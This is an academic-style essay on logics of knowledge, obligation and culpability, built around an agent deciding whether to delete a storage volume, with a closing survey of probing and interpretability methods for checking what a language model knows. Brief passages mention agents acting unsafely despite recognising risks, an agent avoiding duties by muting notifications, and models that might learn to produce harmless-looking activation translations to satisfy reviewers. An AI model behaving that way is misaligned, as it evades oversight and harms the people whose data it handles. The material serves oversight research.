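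More recent logics of knowing how replace the single action with a strategy. In the version that Wang and de Haan (2026), in *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete*, analyse, a group knows how to achieve φ if it has a strategy that meets these conditions:

- It prescribes the same action in all states that the group cannot tell apart, and the group can perform that action in each of them.
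- It always ends after finitely many steps.
- When it ends, φ holds in every state the group still considers possible.

A checker can look for such a strategy by working backwards. It starts with the information sets in which φ holds in every state. It then adds any information set from which some action always leads to a set it already has, and repeats this until there are no more to add.

Let g mean that the volume is gone if it has a backup and still there if it doesn't. After silence, neither deleting nor waiting guarantees g. If the agent can ask an operator whether there is a backup, a "no" leads to an information set in which g already holds, and a "yes" leads to one from which deleting the volume achieves g. The checker therefore adds the information set after silence too, because the agent knows how to achieve g there, even though it doesn't yet know whether it will have to delete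 the volume.

The logic defines a group's knowledge as the pooled knowledge of its members. If an operator can see the backup but cannot delete anything, and an agent can delete but cannot see the backup, then in the logic they together know how to achieve g without exchanging a message, though in practice they would need to exchange one.

Groups also make checking harder, because the number of ways to combine the members' actions can grow exponentially. Wang and de Haan proved that checking for groups is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems. For a single agent, checking takes only polynomial time, because the checker can try the listed actions one by one.

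### Choices, values and "ought"

Knowing how is a matter of ability. Philosophers often use STIT logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", to state what an agent should do.

A STIT model is a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, and plays the role that a run plays elsewhere. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories through that moment into groups. The agent's choice narrows the future to one group, and other agents and chance determine the rest. Any combination of the agents' choices must be possible, and no agent can choose now between histories that separate only later. Each history also has a numerical value.

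Formulas are true or false at a moment on a history:

- □φ ("it is settled that φ") holds if φ holds on every history through the moment, and ◇φ if φ holds on at least one.
- [a]φ ("a sees to it that φ") holds if φ holds on every history in a's current choice.
- K_a φ is defined as before, with a moment on a history in place of a point.
- ⊙_a φ ("a ought to see to it that φ") holds if φ holds on every history in each of a's optimal choices.

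A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. Choice A dominates choice B if, whatever the other agents do at that moment, every history in A is at least as good as every history in B, and the reverse is not true.

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, uses a game to explain the words "whatever the other agents do". Nikolai and another gambler each put down a coin. If the other gambler shows heads, Nikolai's side wins 10 with heads and 9 with tails. If the other gambler shows tails, it wins 5 with heads and 4 with tails. Heads wins 1 more in both cases, so it dominates tails, even though Nikolai's side could win as little as 5 with heads and as much as 9 with tails.

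The philosopher John Horty developed this account in 2001 because a simpler one fails, on which an agent ought to do whatever it does in the best histories. Suppose Nikolai can keep 5 roubles or stake them on a bet that leaves him with 10 or nothing. In the best history he bets and wins, so by the simpler account he ought to bet. By Horty's account, neither choice dominates the other, so he may do either.

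### Horty's three puzzles

In 2019 Horty published three puzzles in which the obvious way to add knowledge fails. This approach combines the operators, so that K_a ⊙_a φ means that the agent knows it ought to see to it that φ. In Ramírez Abarca's version of the puzzles, Dolokhov places a coin on a table and hides it. Nikolai can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet.

| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | What seems correct | What the combined operators imply |
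| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Nikolai need not bet | He knows that he ought to bet |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | He ought not to bet | He does not know that he ought not to bet |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | He has no duty to win | He knows that he ought to win |

In puzzle 1, the only optimal choice is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Both choices are bets, so the agent knows that he ought to bet, although he might lose a guaranteed 5 by doing so.

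In puzzle 2, not betting brings 10 for certain, and a bet brings 10 or less. If the coin shows heads, a bet on heads brings 10 and is also optimal, and the same holds for tails. Not betting is never the only optimal choice, so ⊙_a never requires it.

In puzzle 3, the optimal choice wins whichever way the coin lies, so Nikolai knows that he ought to win. But he has no choice by which he would knowingly win. This violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", if "can" means "can knowingly do".

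Puzzle 1 has the same structure as a well-known problem about ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as flood water rises. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills them all, and blocking neither saves nine. A rescuer who doesn't know where they are should block neither. But the combined operators imply that she knows she ought to block one of the two.

All three puzzles have the same cause. Evaluating K_a ⊙_a φ means finding the best choice for each position of the coin, as if Nikolai could see it, and then looking for what those choices have in common. Both main repairs instead determine which actions are best by comparing each action across all the positions Nikolai considers possible.

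### Horty's repair: action types

In a STIT tree, betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are different choices, because they belong to different moments. To treat them as the same action, Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, label each choice with an action type, such as "bet on heads". Moments that the agent cannot tell apart must offer the same types.

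Horty then ranks the types. One type dominates another if it is at least as good at every moment the agent considers possible, and the reverse is not true. The agent has an epistemic duty to see to it that φ if every undominated type leads to φ at all of those moments. The table gives each type's payoff when the coin shows heads, then when it shows tails.

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
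| Bet on heads | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| No bet | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Undominated types | all three | no bet | both bets |
| Duty | neither to bet nor not to bet | not to bet | to bet, but not to win |

These are the right answers. In puzzle 3, Ramírez Abarca counts "no bet" as optimal too, but by the definition both bets dominate it, since each can win and neither can do worse than not betting. Nikolai has no duty to win in either case, because each bet loses for one position of the coin.

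Ramírez Abarca raises several objections to this solution. In Horty's models, K_a distinguishes between moments but not between histories through the same moment, so an agent can know in this sense only what is already settled. Horty needs a separate operator to express that an agent knows what it is doing. With that operator, agents always know which type of action they are performing, so the logic cannot describe someone who runs a command without knowing which command it is. Also, no finite list of axioms is known to capture the requirement that indistinguishable moments offer the same types of action.

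### A repair without action types

*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) matches choices that the agent cannot tell apart. Nikolai cannot tell betting on heads when the coin shows heads from betting on heads when it shows tails, but he can tell either from betting on tails. The choices he cannot tell apart are therefore the ones Horty would give the same label.

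They keep Horty's original operator ⊙_a for what an agent objectively ought to do, and add a subjective one. A choice A subjectively dominates B if, at every moment the agent considers possible, the equivalents of A are at least as good as the equivalents of B, and the reverse is not true. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ if every equivalent of every undominated choice results in φ. In the puzzles, this means comparing the payoffs in the table above, so the answers are the same. In puzzle 3, Nikolai still knows that he *objectively* ought to win, but he has no subjective duty to do so.

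Subjective duties are suitable for guiding action because they obey two laws. An agent with a subjective duty can knowingly fulfil it, and the agent knows that it has the duty. Neither law holds for objective duties. Neither kind of duty implies the other. In puzzle 2, for example, Nikolai subjectively ought not to bet, but objectively he may.

This solution also has drawbacks. Its models assume that an agent knows only what its own choice guarantees (K_a φ → [a]φ), so an agent can never know what a colleague is choosing at the same moment, however predictable the colleague is. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen themselves criticised and dropped this assumption in another paper of the same year, *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*. They also have a complete set of axioms for both kinds of duty together, but the proof uses models in which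 each history has two values, one for each kind of duty. They admit they have no philosophical reason for this, and in 2023 completeness was still an open question for models with a single value.

### Adding beliefs

Dominance does not depend on how likely each case is, so *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third kind of duty, under which an agent ought to bring about whatever every choice with the highest expected value guarantees.

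Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist must not give an anaesthetic to a patient who has recently eaten. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong about this. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if not, because the patient then dies. Withholding it is worth 0. Suppose the anaesthetist is 90% sure that the patient has fasted.

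- Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, but she doesn't know this.
- Subjectively, she has no duty either way, because each choice is better in one of the two cases.
- By her beliefs, she ought to give it, since this has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and she knows that she ought to.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider this a good reason to excuse her when the patient dies. But the excuse depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a death counted as −99 instead of −1, giving the anaesthetic would have an expected value of −9, and she ought to have withheld it or checked.

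The definition also has an odd consequence, because it weighs each choice with the agent's probabilities conditional on making that choice. Suppose that if the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1, and that otherwise both are worth 0. Giving it then dominates. But if the anaesthetist regards her decision to give it as a sign that the patient has probably eaten, withholding it can have the higher expected value. She would then have a subjective duty to give the anaesthetic and a belief-based duty to withhold it. A designer can avoid this conflict by requiring that the agent's beliefs about the facts not depend on its choice. The deletion agent meets this requirement, because its choice at time 2 is not evidence about the backup.

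### What the deletion agent ought to do after silence

Suppose again that a deletion is worth 1 with a backup and −99 without one, and that asking the operator subtracts c from the total value. We can treat "ask and follow the answer" as one choice.

| Choice after silence | Lost run | Failed run | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 1 | −99 | −51.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and follow the answer | 1 − c | −c | 0.47 − c |

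Objectively, the agent ought to delete in the lost run and wait in the failed run. It ought not to ask in either run, because someone who could see the backup would have no reason to ask. Under the combined operators K_a ⊙_a, the agent therefore knows that it ought not to ask. This is puzzle 1 again, with the cautious option ruled out because it is never the best one in hindsight.

Horty's epistemic duty and the subjective duty avoid this mistake, but they are too permissive. If asking has any small positive cost c, none of the three choices dominates another, so the agent may do any of them, including a blind deletion. If asking is free, it dominates both alternatives and becomes a duty, but a cost of one cent removes that duty.

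The belief-based duty gives the most sensible answer, which, as before, is that the agent should ask when c is below 0.47 and otherwise wait. Unlike the epistemic rule, this duty relies on the probabilities being right. A designer can combine the two by keeping G(delete → K_a b) as a prohibition and using expected value only to choose among the actions it allows.

### Duties that begin when the agent learns something

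Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan studied how information creates duties in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006). In one example, a doctor doesn't know that her neighbour is ill, so she has no duty to treat him until his daughter tells her. In another, a doctor is about to inject a drug to which the patient is allergic. A nurse who knows about both the allergy and the doctor's plan has a duty to speak up.

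In their model, an action is good at a given time if the agent performs it in all of the best histories still possible. An agent has a duty to perform an action if it knows the action is good. The deletion agent acquires a duty to delete the volume when "done" arrives. If no message arrives, it has no duty to delete or to wait, because each is good in only one of the two runs it considers possible. Like the nurse, an operator who sees that the job failed and that the agent is about to delete the volume has a duty to warn the agent.

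These duties apply to particular actions, and Nikolai cannot identify which action is "bet on the right side". So he has no duty to bet in puzzle 1 or to win in puzzle 3. But puzzle 2 remains unsolved, because a correct bet ties with not betting and neither counts as good.

### Avoiding duties by staying ignorant

If a duty applies only once an agent knows something, the agent can avoid the duty by not finding out. Suppose the company requires the agent to delete a volume once it knows of a backup, written F K_a b → F delete. An agent that mutes its notifications never knows of a backup, so it fulfils this duty without deleting anything. It also obeys the safety rule, which permits deletion only when the agent knows of a backup.

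In an example from Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, a hospital whose patient has a heart attack cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed, because it has a duty to monitor its patients. The company can likewise require the agent to find out about backups. The duty b → F K_a b is too strict, since the agent would break it in the lost run through no fault of its own. A better rule covers what the agent controls, for instance by requiring it to read every message that arrives. The company can also close this loophole by counting every delivered message, read or unread, as part of the local state, as it did for probability thresholds.

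Expected value is another reason to look. At these stakes, deleting only after "done" averages 0.81, while an agent that mutes its notifications can do no better than wait, which yields 0. The agent therefore ought to watch the screen unless watching lowers the payoff by more than 0.81.

The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where it treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A similar rule for artificial agents needs an exception for anything the agent has a duty *not* to know, such as which volumes contain medical records.

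### Grades of culpability

When an agent has done harm, what it knew also affects how much blame it deserves. Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009) starts from the grades of guilt in American criminal law. For each grade, the table adds a case in which the deletion agent destroys the only copy of the data.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
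| Purposefully | The agent aims at the outcome | It deletes the volume in order to destroy the data |
| Knowingly | The agent is certain that its action will have the outcome | The network never loses messages, the screen stays blank, and the agent deletes anyway |
| Recklessly | The agent is aware of the risk and acts where a law-abiding person would not | The network sometimes loses messages, and the agent deletes after silence |
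| Negligently | The agent is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it | It mistakes "backup requested" for "backup confirmed" |
| Strict liability | The agent's state of mind is irrelevant | A faulty service sends "done" after a failed job |

Broersen proposes that each grade corresponds to a kind of obligation, and that stronger obligations allow fewer excuses. "I meant no harm" excuses an agent only if the law forbids causing the harm on purpose. If the law forbids causing it knowingly, the agent can still plead that it didn't know what it was doing. If recklessness is enough for a violation, uncertainty about the outcome is no excuse. If negligence is enough, failing to think of the risk is no excuse either. Strict liability allows no excuse based on the agent's state of mind.

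Broersen formalises these grades in a STIT logic in which actions take effect at the next step. In the notation used here, an agent knowingly causes harm h if K_a [a]X h holds. It risks causing h if it cannot rule out that it is doing so, that is, if ¬K_a ¬[a]X h holds. After silence on the unreliable network, only the second formula is true of a deletion, so the agent is reckless but does not knowingly destroy the data. Broersen leaves out the purposeful grade because the logic has no operator for intentions.

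The agent's state of mind is the same in the lost run, but the deletion does no harm there. Criminal law generally requires a guilty act as well as a guilty mind, so a law against destroying the only copy would not apply. The epistemic rule still applies, because it forbids deleting without knowledge, whatever the result.

An agent should be judged by what it knew when it chose, which is usually less than investigators know. In an example from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, a bomb-squad member named Luther cuts a bomb's red wire, which is safe only if a colleague has already activated a fail-safe mechanism. The colleague has not, and the bomb explodes. In one version, Luther cannot know that the mechanism is inactive. In another, he secretly works for the terrorists and has found out. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen excuse him only in the first version, because only in the second did he know how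 to set off the bomb. By their definition, knowing how means that he knew, before choosing, that he had a choice by which he would knowingly set it off.

Broersen also separates ignorance of the facts from ignorance of the rule. Under an old legal principle, not knowing the law is no defence. This is reasonable for people, because they can usually look the law up. An agent that has lost the rule through compaction may have no reason to look it up, so it makes more sense to blame whoever designed the software.

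Negligence is the hardest grade to express in terms of K_a. By the laws of knowledge used throughout, an agent that does not know b also *knows* that it does not know b. An agent that mistakes "backup requested" for "backup confirmed" therefore counts as aware of the risk, and its negligence looks like recklessness. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent considered when it deleted the volume.

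## Checking whether a learned agent has the knowledge attributed to it

To tell a negligent deletion from a reckless one, an investigator has to find out what the agent took into account. Establishing that K_a b holds is not enough, because K_a b expresses attributed knowledge, which an analyst ascribes without examining how the agent processes what it observes.

Even a lamp switch has knowledge under the definition of K_a. Suppose the switch's local state is its position, and the lamp can light only when the switch is on, though the bulb may have burned out. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is off, because the lamp is never lit in that position. When the switch is on, it does not know whether the lamp is lit. Moses applies the definition to a jellyfish that never stings itself. The cell that fires the sting must know that it is not about to hit the jellyfish's own body. Such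 statements describe the information available to a system, without implying that it has thoughts or feelings. Moses notes that a designer can make them about a ten-line program.

K_a follows Rosenschein's "situated automata" approach. The classical approach in AI, as Fagin and colleagues described it in 1986, instead counted what a machine had stored in its data structures as knowledge. A neural network stores no readable formulas, but researchers who search its internal activity for a representation of a fact are again asking something like the classical question.

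### Three gaps between the model and the agent

Suppose an analyst attributes K_a b to the deletion agent after "done" has appeared. The attribution can mislead the company in three ways.

The analyst can easily omit from the set of runs something that can really happen, such as a faulty service sending "done" after a failed job. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob "Hello" over a line that may be down. She then knows that either the line is up and Bob knows it, or the line is down and Bob does not know that it is down. An earlier model of communicating robots had ruled out this combination. The proof relied on Bob telling Alice what he did not know, and so assumed that the fact in question could not stop his message. An analyst makes the same mistake by letting the agent infer that a backup succeeded because no failure alarm sounded, when a power cut could have stopped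 both the backup and the alarm.

The information may also be present but take too long to extract, as with the cryptographic receipt that takes a century to check. The same happens if the service always sends a 1 for success or a 0 for failure under ordinary public-key encryption, and the agent lacks the key to decrypt it. Each encrypted text can come from only one of the two messages, so by the definition the agent knows the result. If the service instead hides the digit with a fresh random key that the agent never sees, every encrypted text could come from either message, and the agent does not know the result however long it computes.

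Finally, the agent may work out the fact and not use it. A trained network might represent "done" in its activity and still delete the volume at time 2 whatever the screen has shown. In the delivered run, K_a b is true and the deletion looks correct. The problem is visible only in the other runs, where the network deletes the volume as well.

A reviewer who could test every run would not need to look inside the network. If an agent deletes in the delivered run and never in the failed run, it must be responding to a difference between them, and the only difference it can observe is "done". But a language model has far too many possible contexts to test them all, so evidence about its internals is useful mainly because it may help predict what the agent will do in the untested ones.

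### Algorithmic knowledge

Under the definition of K_a, agents know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. This is called the problem of logical omniscience, and logicians have proposed several remedies. Fagin and Halpern (1988) added a list of formulas that the agent is aware of, and counted a formula as known only if it was on the list and K_a held for it. Kurt Konolige gave the agent some basic facts and a set of inference rules, and counted as known only what it could derive from them. In step logics, the agent draws its conclusions over time, so it may know a premise now and the conclusion only later.

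Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, offer a framework that covers much of this work. They split the agent's local state into a pair (A, ℓ), where ℓ is its data and A is the algorithm it uses to work out what it knows. Given a formula and the data, the algorithm answers "Yes" (the agent knows the formula), "No" (it does not) or "?" (the algorithm cannot tell). They then define a second knowledge operator:

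> X_a φ holds at a point if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", where (A, ℓ) is agent a's local state at that point.

The algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when K_a φ is true and "No" only when K_a φ is false. It is complete if it never answers "?". The table shows three algorithms that the deletion agent could use to decide whether it knows b.

| Algorithm | After "done" | After blanks only | Sound? | Complete? |
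| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search all stored screens for "done" | Yes | No | yes | yes |
| Always answer "?" | ? | ? | yes | no |
| Always answer "Yes" | Yes | Yes | no | yes |

If the algorithm is sound, X_a b implies K_a b, and therefore b. Otherwise, X_a b is only a belief. When the service encrypts its result, an agent without the key has to answer "?", so K_a b can be true while X_a b is false. Halpern and colleagues also use encryption as an example, along with blackjack, where an expert and a novice draw very different conclusions from the same information.

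A designer can write the rule as G(delete → X_a b), which is at least as strict as the epistemic rule if the algorithm is sound. X_a is often closer to what engineers mean by "knows". For example, they may have a sender repeat a message until it "knows" the message has arrived. In practice the sender waits for an acknowledgement, even if a third party's message has already given it enough information to infer the arrival.

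Algorithmic knowledge accounts for the computation an agent needs to extract information. Whether the agent's algorithm is sound still depends on the set of runs, so searching for "done" would be unsound if a faulty backup service could report "done" wrongly.

The definition makes the algorithm part of the local state because the existence of a correct algorithm proves very little about the agent. At any given point, either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" is right about whether the agent knows b, but the agent has no way to tell which. A similar problem arises when researchers train a classifier to extract a fact from a neural network's activity. If the classifier succeeds, there is an algorithm that extracts the fact with little computation, but the network itself may not run anything like it.

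### Asking the agent

The simplest test is to ask the agent how confident it is. Its reports are calibrated if, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90%. Calibration is a weak requirement, because if backup jobs succeed with probability 0.9, an agent that never looks at its screen and always reports 90% is perfectly calibrated. An agent that reports 100% after "done" and 47% after silence is also perfectly calibrated.

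These two agents differ in how well their reports separate runs with a backup from runs without one. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for the agent that ignores its screen and 0.95 for the one that reads it.

Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had language models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it or withdrew it. In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers reached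 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings were usually much better at predicting whether the model would commit, and four reasoning models showed the same pattern. A deletion agent's high confidence may therefore be better evidence that it is about to delete than that a backup exists.

General questions about safety are even less informative. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 risky situations, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. The models recognised more than 98% of the risks when given a short description, but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when they had to continue the task themselves.

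The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because every description involved a risk, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Agents had also already gone wrong in these situations. But another result suggests that the models did have usable knowledge. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o review each of its proposed actions in a separate step, with the help of a short abstract description, its rate of safe behaviour rose from 9% to 72%.

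### Reading a fact from the network's activity

A neural network computes lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of these numbers. By 2023, several groups had used probes to separate true statements from false ones, and Burns and colleagues had done so without labelling any statements. This work suggested that models might know more than their answers show.

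*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. On roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, measured knowledge was 40% higher with the probe than with output probabilities, averaged over three models. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

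Comparing a probe with only a model's answer can exaggerate how deeply the model's knowledge is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, as half of them did. The model answered "yes" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

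Most of this information had reached the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89, but it never fell low enough to produce a "no", even for invalid conclusions. Moving the threshold by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples raised it by about as much. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe outperformed the output scores by less than 0.01.

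Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose a model whose answers carry no information:

| Do the output scores separate true from false? | Does a probe? | Diagnosis | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | the threshold is in the wrong place | correct one number |
| no | yes | the output conceals the fact | use the internal activity |
| no | no | no sign that the model has worked out the fact | a better model or more information |

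A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because moving a threshold leaves rankings unchanged. But Villuri and colleagues raise another doubt about probes applied to written answers. When they had models write out conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

They define knowledge by *usable* information, meaning how well a linear classifier can predict the fact. Ordinary mutual information, which measures statistical dependence whatever the cost of extracting it, would be unsuitable. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about the backup than the text on the screen does. By that measure, an encrypted message is also as informative as a readable one if only one message fits it. (K_a differs from mutual information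 too, since it allows no exceptions.)

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which were dangerous. The model flagged 65 of these (45%), while a probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. However, physicians had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, and 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of each case would have an AUC of 0.83. The probe did better, but its score probably overstates what the model had worked out about the danger.

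A reviewer also has to choose the right fact to probe for. In the running example, nothing on the screen distinguishes the lost run from the failed one, so a probe for b can exceed an AUC of 0.95 only by using an unintended clue in the test data, such as a naming habit for volumes with backups. A better target is whether "done" has appeared for this volume, which the agent can observe.

### Changing the activity to see whether the action changes

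Even a perfect probe cannot show whether the network uses the fact. Researchers test this by changing the network's activity and seeing whether the agent's action changes too.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the model's average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked through 500 other questions, which it could decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

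This is good evidence that the activity helps determine whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The high-confidence questions were those where the model favoured its best answer over abstaining by the widest margin, so the difference may partly represent a reluctance to abstain. The push towards confidence gave the model no new information, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%. A similar push could make a deletion agent delete after a blank screen.

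Attempts to correct errors this way have been less successful. Basu and colleagues tried four methods on their medical cases. The best corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 missed dangers, but turned 4 of its 65 correct warnings into errors. At a lower strength, the same method corrected 5 misses, while a push in a random direction corrected 7. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) likewise reports that probes could detect information about correctness in six code-writing models, but that steering the models did not reliably improve their results.

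One explanation is that the direction a probe finds differs from the one that drives the model's answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested this by removing a wrong value from the material the model was working with. The share of cases in which the probe signalled an error fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but the model's accuracy did not improve to match.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared the two directions. They studied when four small Qwen and Llama models use a calculator, a decision that resembles the deletion agent's choice between acting and asking. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it made at least one mistake in ten attempts without it. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, the models' calculator use did not match their need in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases.

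Failing to use the calculator when it is needed is a more dangerous mismatch than using it unnecessarily. Qwen3-8B mostly used it unnecessarily, and failed to use it when needed in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 39% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the calculator and another to predict whether it would use it. In the late layers that produce the next word, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions. In most mismatches between need and use in the two larger models, the first probe was right about the need and the model acted against its prediction. The first probe may partly be measuring how long and complicated the problem looks, so this is not clear evidence that the models recognise their own limits. Even so, when software outside the model used the probe to force or block calculator calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on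 new arithmetic problems fell from 42% to 9%.

### Translating activity into text

A probe can test only for a fact that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a more open-ended tool, made by training the company's model Claude to translate activations into readable text. According to the accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

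A translation might show that the deletion agent has confused "backup requested" with "backup confirmed", but a reviewer would need other evidence to confirm it. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer they come from. In some examples, editing a translation and feeding the change back into the model changed the model's output, which is stronger evidence than the text alone. The commentary also warns against rewarding models for harmless-looking translations, because the models might learn to satisfy the reader.

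### A procedure for a reviewer

Suppose the deletion agent is a trained language model, and a reviewer has to decide whether to write K_a b at the points where the agent deletes a volume.

1. Record the agent's local state at each deletion, which means the exact text in its context. If compaction has removed "done", the agent no longer has that information, even if the log does.
2. Look for a run in which the agent has the same context but no backup exists. Engineers can make jobs fail on purpose, delay messages and cut the power. A single such run refutes K_a b. If they find none, there may still be a fault that nobody thought of.
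3. Test the agent on contexts that differ only in the evidence: "done" for this volume, "done" for another volume, "backup requested", and a blank screen. It should delete only in the first case. It does have to delete there, because an agent that never deletes would pass all the other tests. If it makes no deletions in 3,000 independent trials without proper evidence, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1% in situations like those tested. The rate may be higher in unfamiliar contexts or under attack.
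4. Train a probe to detect whether "done" has appeared for this volume, and test it on new kinds of context. Compare it with the model's own scores for deleting and waiting, and with a classifier that sees only incidental features such as the length of the log. A good result means that the fact is available in an easily usable form, but the agent may still ignore it.
5. Copy the relevant activity from a delivered run into a failed run, and the other way round. If the agent then deletes in the failed run and waits in the delivered one, and random changes of the same size do not have this effect, the activity helps to guide the choice. Other activity might still trigger a deletion in other contexts.

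The record of the context and the search for a run without a backup are enough to justify writing K_a b if the reviewer also states which runs the model includes. The reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the network's internals, and K_a b can be true even if the network ignores the message. If the behavioural tests, the probe and the swaps also succeed, the reviewer can add that the agent extracts the fact and uses it under the tested conditions.

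These results do not guarantee that the agent will obey the rule in its next context. The company should therefore keep the knowledge test for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a volume, in a gate outside the network. It should use the evidence about the agent to estimate how often the gate will have to intervene.
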